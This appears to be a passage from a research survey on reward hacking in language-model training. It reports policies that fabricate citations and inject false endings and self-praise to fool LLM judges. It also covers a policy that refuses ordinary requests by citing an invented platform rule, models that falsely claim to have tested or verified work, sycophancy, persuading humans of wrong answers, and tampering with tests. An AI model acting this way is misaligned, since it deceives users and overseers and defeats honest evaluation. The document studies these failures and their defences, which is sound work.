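The result shows that a grader that counts citations would reward post-trained behaviour, but it doesn't show that the graders used in training counted them. Half of the preference model's training answers came from post-trained checkpoints. If the labels recorded which half each answer came from, the preference model learned to recognise post-trained answers, and the 86% mainly shows that citation counts also distinguish such answers in a new model family. Real graders can behave differently. GPT-4o-mini, for example, marked answers down for added references.

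### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure-but-real questions, where a reference exists but the model is unlikely to remember it.

A flat bonus for citing leads to the same prediction. Suppose it makes any citation ten times as likely relative to no citation. On an obscure question, a model that starts with fabricated citations in 5% of its answers and real ones in none ends with fabricated citations in 34%. On a well-known question, it might start with fabricated citations in 5% of its answers and real ones in 20%. The fabricated share then reaches only 15%, because the bonus also makes real citations more common.

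The data did not show this pattern. The odds rose by a further factor of 1.09 per stage on obscure questions compared with known-real ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). On unanswerable questions, they rose more slowly than on known-real ones, by a relative factor of 0.70. Fabrication on those questions began at a high rate, which may have left less room for an increase, but the study did not test that explanation.

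The plan called for 23 checkpoints, which would have given the study a 97.5% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With only twelve, the chance was 73%. Naboulsi discovered this shortfall after seeing the null result, then set a rule for adding three more checkpoints before generating answers from them. The additions raised the chance to 83%, but the factor for obscure questions became 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. The larger sample therefore counts against the prediction, although the chance of detecting the effect was still only 69% at the strictest threshold for multiple tests.

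### How reliable the labels are

The author alone produced all the human labels used to validate the judge, so there is no measure of how often another expert would agree with them.

In a check of 50 citations, the automated labels matched the author's 96% of the time, but labeling every citation real would have scored 88%. A harder check used 150 citations and gave more weight to groups common in the full data. The automated labels scored 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for labeling every citation real. They identified 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the fabrication labels were correct.

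The database lookup also confirmed some fabricated citations. Of 20 citations it had confirmed, the author judged 8 fabricated. The judge then reviewed 6,852 confirmed citations in answers whose label could still change, and the main figures above include its corrections. Without those corrections, the interaction falls from 47.8 points to 33.5 and the difference from the length control falls from 28.4 points to 12.6, but both results keep the same direction.

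The judge also changed during the study. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500, while it was searching less. Its searching recovered for the last 7,980, but the share was still 50%. The mix of citations had barely changed, so the judge had probably become more likely to label a citation fabricated.

The drift matters most for absolute rates such as 56.7%. It would distort comparisons between prompts or training stages only if it affected some more than others. Tests by period found no clear sign of uneven drift across stages (p = 0.83) or prompts (p = 0.12). A test based on the judge's recorded search effort did find a difference between prompts, almost entirely in answers to the prompt that invited uncertainty. When the judge rechecked 500 earlier citations, its verdict changes did not differ detectably between prompts, but each prompt had only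 about 62 citations per period.

Naboulsi's conclusion on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study covers open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and provides no direct evidence about the leading closed ones.

### What varying the reward would add

An experiment could distinguish between instruction-following and reward hacking as causes of fabricated citations by training copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts with different rewards. One copy would earn a bonus for any citation, another only for citations of real sources that support the claim, and a third would earn no citation bonus. Researchers would compare how often each copy fabricates citations when the prompt asks for sources and when it doesn't.

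If instruction-following were the only cause, the copies would fabricate at similar rates. If the unchecked bonus contributed, the first copy would fabricate more than the third, probably on bare questions too. Varying the size of the bonus would be a further test. A larger bonus should have a predictably larger effect, because under the standard KL-penalised formula, doubling the bonus squares the factor by which it multiplies the odds of citing.

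### A reward for legal citations

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on a reward that paid directly for citations. They used GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The reward for an answer *y* was

$$r(y) = 1.0\,\tilde c(y) + 0.7\,\tilde l(y) + 0.3\,\tilde w(y)$$

where the terms measure citations, legal jargon and length in words. Each one is the number of standard deviations above or below the starting model's average, capped at three. Correct answers earned nothing extra.

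| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citation patterns per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers with the required "Yes" or "No" line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when the model gave that line | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Citation patterns became about eleven times as common, so a policy can learn to cite more when citations raise its reward. But the reward was a hand-written formula, so the run does not show that a learned grader would reward citations. The run also used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

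The citation term had more than three times the weight of the length term, but length changed by 1.84 standard deviations and citations by only 0.56. The model's low initial propensity to cite may explain this. It started with 0.056 citation patterns per answer, so at most about 37% of groups of eight answers would have contained one. Length varied in nearly every group, so GRPO could reward it from the first step.

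Sahoo and Shenk did not show that any of the citations was false. In a separate set of 84 answers, they extracted 12 case names, 8 of them distinct. All passed a check that accepts any name of the form "X v. Y" with at least three letters on each side, but Sahoo and Shenk did not look the cases up in a legal database. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, which they take as a sign of a memorised pattern. The extraction software kept only one word for each party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a shortened form of a real case, *International Shoe v. Washington*.

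The larger change was that the trained model mostly stopped answering. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that it is optimal under such a reward. They assume that an answer's citations, jargon and length do not depend on whether it commits to "Yes" or "No". Under that assumption, a long essay scores the same with or without a verdict. Withholding the verdict scores higher only if answers that commit tend to be shorter.

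One simpler explanation is the length limit. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, and generation stopped after 256 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Answers grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to an average of 250 in its second half, so many were probably cut off before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned preference for not committing, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. The 65.7% accuracy comes from about 35 answers, so it is only weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

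### Research agents that cite retrieved pages

Research agents search for documents before they answer, so training can require them to cite something they have found. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to identify the paper that a published passage originally cited. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from an academic index, which rules out nonexistent references but not irrelevant ones.

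In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that learn to call search tools without relying on the results. They call this *tool-call hacking* and attribute it to rewards that check only the format and the final answer. Part of their own reward checks that each cited identifier matches a retrieved item. An agent could pass that check by citing a retrieved but irrelevant page, so they add a reward that depends on whether altering the cited evidence changes how useful the agent judges that evidence to be.

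An agent rewarded for supporting its claims with citations can cite every page it found in the hope that one supports the claim. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and subtracts points for irrelevant citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on support and 40% on format, so a well-formatted citation can earn credit even if it doesn't support the claim. The judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the source, which could favour copying.

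In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model on the same questions but with different rewards. One copy earned a reward only for the right final answer. The other could earn more for a right answer if its cited pages supported the intermediate facts. With the paper's weights, a right answer earned 0.7 without such support and 1.0 if it was the best supported in its group.

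They then compared the models on questions that all of them had answered correctly. Each question involved an average of 10.1 facts to establish.

| Model | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Added reward for supported facts | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers left fewer claims supported than before, while rewarding support produced a modest gain. The comparison covers support from retrieved pages, not invented references, but it shows that the choice of reward can change how well an agent documents its answers. The second reward used the same measure as the evaluation. A manual check found the judge 95.1% accurate on 164 verdicts, but these were for outputs from before reinforcement learning, when the model had not yet trained against the judge.

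In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with an agent that writes long reports and links its claims to retrieved passages. Its training included a reward for citations that support the relevant claims. On questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, by 25.2 points. Recall, the share of claims with adequate citations, rose by 20.0 points. A different judge from the one used in training measured these gains, so they are less likely to reflect one judge's quirks.

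Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 steps because it was slowing training and no longer improving results. Citation performance later dropped, and they restored the reward from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The drop suggests the other rewards were not enough to maintain well-supported citations, although in a separate comparison, overall performance was similar with and without the citation reward.

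## Policies that vouch for their own answers

A policy whose only reward is a judge's score can learn to praise its own answers and to invent rules that excuse them. Liu and colleagues saw this in their study of reasoning judges, where nobody had planted the behaviour in the training runs. Their study is the most direct evidence that a policy can discover authority claims by training against a judge, though it covers self-assessment and invented rules, not professional credentials. Widely used models also falsely claim to have tested or verified something, but the evidence that graders cause those claims is weaker.

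### Small judges that imitate a large one

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason in writing before scoring make better graders for training. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 on how well they followed the user's instruction. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these judges learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, a step called distillation. They then practised through reinforcement learning, in which a predicted score *ŝ* for an answer with gold score *s* earned

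$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

so a judge that missed by three points still earned about 0.89.

The small judges then provided the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored each policy on 1,000 separate prompts.

Most policies ended with a score close to 9 from the judge that trained them, whatever its type. The gold judge's scores varied much more. In the table, agreement with the gold judge is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

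| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | What happened to the policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores directly with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, no distillation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

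### Why the gold scores fell for some judges and rose for others

Policies trained against the direct-scoring judges found answers that the small judge overrated but the gold judge did not. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline that followed, but did not prevent it. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter judge, a KL penalty did not prevent the decline either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

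A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether the gold scores of policies trained against it would rise. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, yet its policies' gold scores fell. The two reasoning judges with agreement of about 86 also had opposite outcomes. The one whose policies' gold scores kept rising had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

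With a distilled judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still declined, though less severely than with a direct judge of that size. Judges distilled from short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse reward hacking than judges distilled from reasoning of about 200 tokens. The strongest policies came from judges that wrote about 980 tokens.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for policies to score well with it. One explanation is that distillation passes on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skills. A judge trained only on scores makes mistakes on unusual answers that the gold judge scores correctly. A judge trained to reason like the gold judge may make the same mistakes as the gold judge, so that both overrate the same answers. The study did not test this explanation directly, but the content of the high-scoring answers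 supports it.

### A refusal with a perfect score

The researchers read roughly 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had mostly learned to refuse. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model declined and said that a platform policy forbade the task. It then added text that made the answer look finished, an assessment that called the refusal correct, and a detailed rule against writing essays or discussing habits. It repeated the rule and the praise many times. The researchers found the same strategy consistently across the examples they read.

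Neither the user's request nor the judge's instructions contained such a rule. The gold judge nevertheless treated it as real in its written reasoning, repeated the answer's self-praise almost word for word, and gave the refusal a 9.

Liu and colleagues had instructed the judge to look for text crafted to win a high score and to rate any such answer very poorly, because policies in their preliminary runs had also tried to manipulate the judge. They later rewrote the instructions in several ways to target this particular pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

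The strategy took a long time to appear. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who stopped at step 500 would probably have missed it. With longer training, the results looked like a breakthrough on both the training score and the gold check, and a developer would have had to read the answers to see that they weren't.

### The same policy on a public benchmark

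Unlike the grader used in training, the Arena-Hard-V2 judge, here GPT-4.1, compares two answers instead of scoring one, and the benchmark's 750 prompts come from a different source. The Llama policy still scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind OpenAI's o3. These scores include style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with a distilled 8-billion-parameter judge that compares pairs of answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long as training on scores for individual answers, so they ran it only on a small scale.

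| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama policy, single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |

The study gives no benchmark scores for the Llama model before this training. For comparison, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on hard prompts with style control.

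The single-score policy did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. A refusal may be less convincing next to a working program, but this was not tested in the study. The pairwise policy did not have this weakness, and in the published example it answered the request instead of refusing it. It surrounded the answer with repeated praise and false endings, and added formatting requirements that the user had never set but that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 mistook these for the user's and marked the rival answer down for not following them.

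The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. A difference in exposure could also explain it, because the Llama model may already have been writing more refusals that cited a policy before training. Counting such refusals in each starting model's answers would test this.

### Authority claims and prompt injection

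The invented rule and the self-praise are both authority claims. Like an invented reference, the rule cites a document that does not exist, but it appeals to someone's power to forbid a task rather than to anyone's knowledge.

The false endings and the added requirements are forms of *prompt injection*, meaning text inside an answer that a judge mistakes for instructions or for material from someone else.

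In these answers, the authority claims may depend on the injection for their effect. If a judge treats the answer as finished, it may take the praise that follows as another evaluator's opinion and the rule as a genuine notice from the platform. The praise would then work like a label from outside the answer, and such labels do sway judges. The gold judge accepted the rule as fact, which fits this reading. The experiment therefore does not show whether a judge would still accept the praise if it recognized it as part of the answer.

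No experiment has removed the false ending, the rule and the praise one at a time to measure what each contributes. Researchers could run this ablation on the finished answers, with no further training, by deleting one component from each refusal and rescoring the refusal with the gold judge. If the refusal still scored 9 without the false ending, the authority claims would account for much of the score. If the score collapsed, the false ending would be essential.

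The pairwise policy allows only a partial comparison. Its example has no refusal and no platform rule, so a policy can score highly without either. But both policies produce false endings and self-praise, so comparing them doesn't separate these two components, which most need separating.

### One run in sixteen

In a smaller case, a judge accepted wrong answers even though it had the right ones to compare them with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and rewarded those it marked correct.

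For about 400 steps nothing unusual happened. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct climbed from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. None of the other 15 runs did this.

Su then tested the final model on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. Training therefore raised the judged score about sixfold without making the reference answer any more common. Su does not explain why this sample gave 31.3% when the training chart peaked near 95%.

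Word matching is a crude test because it can miss correct answers that are worded differently. But on the same sample, it roughly agreed with GPT-4o for the untrained model, so it probably didn't miss most of the trained model's correct answers. The judge's overall results were also consistent, as the share of answers marked correct stayed between 32% and 34% when Su repeated the grading five times.

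The trained model wrote longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Its answers included a fabricated "Key context" section 55% of the time, compared with at most 13% in other runs. Headings and bullet points only affect layout, but this section can serve as an authority signal because it presents background information as if it supported the answer.

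*More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a similar gap between judged and real accuracy when a model judges its own answers in self-play, so this failure does not require a separate judge.

### How much of the effect was layout

To test the role of layout, Su had GPT-4o add structure, headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing what they said. GPT-4o then graded the new versions. In a second test, GPT-5 did the reformatting. The table gives the share of answers marked correct.

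| Model and questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Anomalous run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Anomalous run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

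Su concludes that the anomalous run's scores came entirely from its formatting, because reformatting helped the other models but not this one. Three of the four comparisons fit that conclusion. In the fourth, GPT-4o's reformatting raised the anomalous run's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the untrained model's.

Layout seems to explain only part of the effect. On SimpleQA, the anomalous run scored 26 points above the untrained model. Reformatting raised the untrained model's score by 12 to 14.7 points, or about half of that gap. On HotpotQA, it closed between 27% and 45% of the gap. The rest could come from the fabricated context, the greater length, or a layout that suited the judge better than GPT-4o's.

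Even this rough split assumes that reformatting did not change the answers' content. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of these questions correctly themselves, so they may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Su does not report how many reformatted answers contained the reference. A cleaner experiment would edit two copies of the anomalous run's own answers, removing the "Key context" sections from one and converting the other to plain paragraphs with those sections left in.

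Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one under which the grader judges only whether two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. The old prompt had produced it in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, 40 runs in a row would avoid it by luck about 8% of the time. Grading the old answers with the new prompt would show more directly whether the change helped.

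A reference answer does not fully protect a judge from being fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges, including ones with a reference, often accepted answers consisting only of a symbol or a generic lead-in to step-by-step reasoning. The lead-in is a very small authority signal, since it suggests reasoning that never follows.

### Checks that never took place

The pairwise Llama policy also claimed to have tested code, although it had no means of running any. A user had asked for a Python script to save a picture from a video every ten seconds, and the policy answered that the script had passed a test on a Mac. It also told the user to install two packages, then said that the script needed only Python's standard library. This single example can't show whether training made such claims more common.

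Models with tools make similar claims in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, examines 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version. Anthropic had Claude search the records for mistakes that a competent employee would not make and group them.

| Type of mistake | Uses affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
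| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, the model edited a workflow for revenue reports. It ran several checks without executing the workflow, then told the user that it had verified the change end to end. The user immediately ran the workflow, and it failed. In another case, the model reported that a flaw in a password store might let one customer's requests use another customer's credentials. It had opened a session to test this but had done nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the model admitted that it had never run the test.

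In separate monitoring of its internal use, Anthropic found a case in which the model failed to find the checksum that would show whether a software package had been altered, then falsely reported that the package had passed verification. It found security-related fabrications in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

These counts come from one company's employees and from a model's search of their records, so they are not rates for the general public. They may also be too low, because a false claim of verification is hard to spot if the work happens to succeed.

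Anthropic also tested whether models admit failure when a user asks for a summary. The researchers gave each model the record of a coding task with clear signs of trouble, such as failing tests, and asked what it had done. They chose records in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. The test counts both false statements and silence about a failed check as dishonest.

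### Causes other than reward

An agent may also overclaim because its tools mislead it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool messages that left out important disclosures with clear versions that included them. Agents overclaimed much less with the clear versions, except when the messages were about provenance. In one item, a search returned 20 documents from 1920 and the assistant said the archive held exactly 20. Models asked to verify the agents' claims reversed most of their verdicts once they saw the clearer message. A grader that sees only what the agent saw can therefore approve the same mistake.

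Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in which a tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined, citing a made-up policy or limitation. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a damaged, outdated or empty value.

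These results show models inventing policies in a test that did not train them against a judge, so an invented policy in the Llama experiment does not prove that the judge's rewards produced it. But if a model already makes up policies occasionally before this training, a judge that accepts them can reinforce the behavior.

Asking a model to think again may not correct a false claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model with tools made 33 unsupported final claims in 512 first responses. It withdrew all 33 when given evidence against them, and none when given a reply with no information. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that the corrections were prompted by new evidence rather than by another turn of conversation.

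### Declarations of compliance and the reward for them

The closest evidence that graders encourage such statements in a leading model comes from Anthropic's study of *grader awareness*, meaning internal signs that a model expects its work to be graded. Using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions, the researchers found these signs mostly in coding tasks they had classed as vulnerable to exploitation of model-based graders. The signs became more common during training, but the model's visible text almost never mentioned the grader.

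They then weakened the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked. In its messages to users, the model less often declared that it was following instructions, advertised its own good conduct or flagged small decisions as judgment calls. Its reward for behaviour on these tasks also fell, as would be expected if the grader had been rewarding such statements. Flagging judgment calls is a form of hedging, so this grader seems to have rewarded some expressions of doubt, unlike the reward models that penalise them.

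A model that says it followed instructions may well have done so, and Anthropic did not measure how often such claims were false. The company describes the effects as mostly superficial and saw no marked rise in misconduct when it weakened the representation. It ran this study on a version of Mythos 5 that differs from the released model in important ways.

Expecting a grader is not the only cause of these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became rarer and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly.

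## Links with sycophancy and with training to persuade people

Like sycophancy, which repeats what the reader already believes, an authority claim wins approval without making the answer more likely to be right. It does so by giving the reader a reason to stop checking. In experiments on sycophancy and persuasion, training or selection often made answers more convincing without making them more accurate. These results are only indirect evidence about authority claims, because none of the experiments counted stated credentials or cited sources before and after training.

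### An expert who disagrees with the user

Suppose a user writes that cooked rice keeps for a week in the refrigerator and asks for confirmation. A model that poses as a food microbiologist and answers four days claims authority but contradicts the user. The table gives made-up scores from two graders. Both add 0.4 points for the credential and 0.3 for agreeing with the user, but only the second checks the storage time, and it deducts 0.5 if the time is wrong.

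| Answer | Grader that doesn't know | Grader that knows |
|---|---|---|
| "Four days." | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, a week is fine." | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "As a food microbiologist, I'd say four days." | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "As a food microbiologist, I can confirm that a week is fine." | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Training against the first grader would combine the two habits, producing a policy that claims expertise and agrees with everyone. The second grader gives its highest score to an answer that claims expertise and corrects the user, so the credential bonus offsets the penalty for disagreeing. The same bonus does harm when the user is right and the policy is wrong. In that case, the first grader would give 0.4 to an answer that claims expertise and contradicts the user, but only 0.3 to one that agrees without claiming expertise.

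A policy also has more chances to state a credential than to agree with the user, because agreement requires the user to have expressed or implied an opinion, while a credential fits almost any question. However, policies are probably much more prone to agree with users than to state a credential.

### What annotators reward

The usual account of where sycophancy comes from is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied the preference data behind early assistants. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset on 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict annotators' choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive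 features, although annotators also favoured truthful answers.

One of the features was whether an answer was more authoritative and assertive. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal, so an authoritative tone could raise or lower it by at most about that much. Even a 6-point advantage can matter in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% win rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.24, which at a beta of 0.1 would raise the share of answers with the feature from 2% to about 19%.

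Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These rates apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods, because the researchers selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 samples using another reward model.

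Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and slanted its feedback towards their tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

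A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. It separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. An LLM judge rated how far answers agreed with users in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues drew from. Each margin below is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

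| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement seems to come from cases where the user is right. Chatbot Arena has a large margin in favor of agreement on invalid moral claims, perhaps because its voters judge answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the role of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to agree more broadly. Preference data could likewise teach a model to give references more broadly, even if most of the references in the data are real and useful.

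The researchers also tested whether a judge's instructions can make the trained model sycophantic. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and against paired rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. A similar experiment could put "expertise" or "thoroughness" in the rubric and count how many credentials and references the trained model writes.

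Some inappropriate agreement comes from sources other than graders. In 14 existing models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points with no further training.

### Convincing people who have little time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The models are now old and small, with 7 billion parameters, but few other experiments have had people judge answers from before and after training.

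The question-answering policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, the first trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the second on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. A separate policy wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This reward imitated how people check code and did not use a learned grader.

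The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. Readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
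|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so an easier set of questions doesn't explain the rise. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the policies improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

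Some of the evaluators' mistakes involved answers that claimed to have sources. In one example, the trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated quotations and economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The untrained policy also fabricated evidence, but what it made up was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Training therefore seems to have made fabricated evidence more persuasive. Wen and colleagues did not count how often either policy fabricated evidence, so the study can't show whether training made fabrication more common.

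Evaluators spent at least as long checking after training as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code, averaging 558 seconds rather than 540. If false evidence gave readers a reason to stop checking, it must have changed what they looked for, not how long they worked. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so few readers could have read one in full. Someone who must choose which parts to check may be especially likely to rely on a quotation that appears to come from the passage.

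### Whether one habit leads to another

If learning to exploit one flaw in a grader makes a policy more likely to exploit others, a policy trained to flatter might also start claiming expertise. In earlier work on reward tampering, Anthropic studied in a controlled setting how simple ways of gaming a reward can develop into more worrying behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that training a policy to game code also made it more sycophantic, and vice versa. They trained one policy to exploit a fixed reward model on coding tasks, where it could hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Training another policy on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

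These policies also earned a reward for evading a detector that the researchers trained alongside them. Ordinary training against a reward model doesn't include this reward, so the transfer might be weaker there. Comparing these policies with one trained to code honestly for the same length of time would show how much of the increase came from gaming and how much from prolonged training on code. The sycophancy test measured whether a policy gave up a correct answer when a user objected. A policy that claims to be an expert might instead hold its ground, so the result does not imply that gaming code would lead to more claims of expertise.

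The detector itself is a possible defence. It reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that an answer earned its score honestly. In later training, the policy receives

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *R* is the original score and γ sets how severely the detector cuts it. In a test set of high-scoring answers, genuine answers averaged a score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score alone barely separated them. The detector gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ set to 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one at 0.21 keeps about 4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy was 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 36.4% with the detector, close to the 34.1% measured before training.

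A detector trained on sycophancy also recognised excessive length reasonably well, and vice versa (AUC 0.75 to 0.77). Detection transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two habits (0.55 to 0.62), even though training on code had raised sycophancy substantially. This suggests that the policy learned something general about exploiting its reward and that code gaming and sycophancy did not depend on one shared flaw in the reward model. The tests did not include invented credentials or references.

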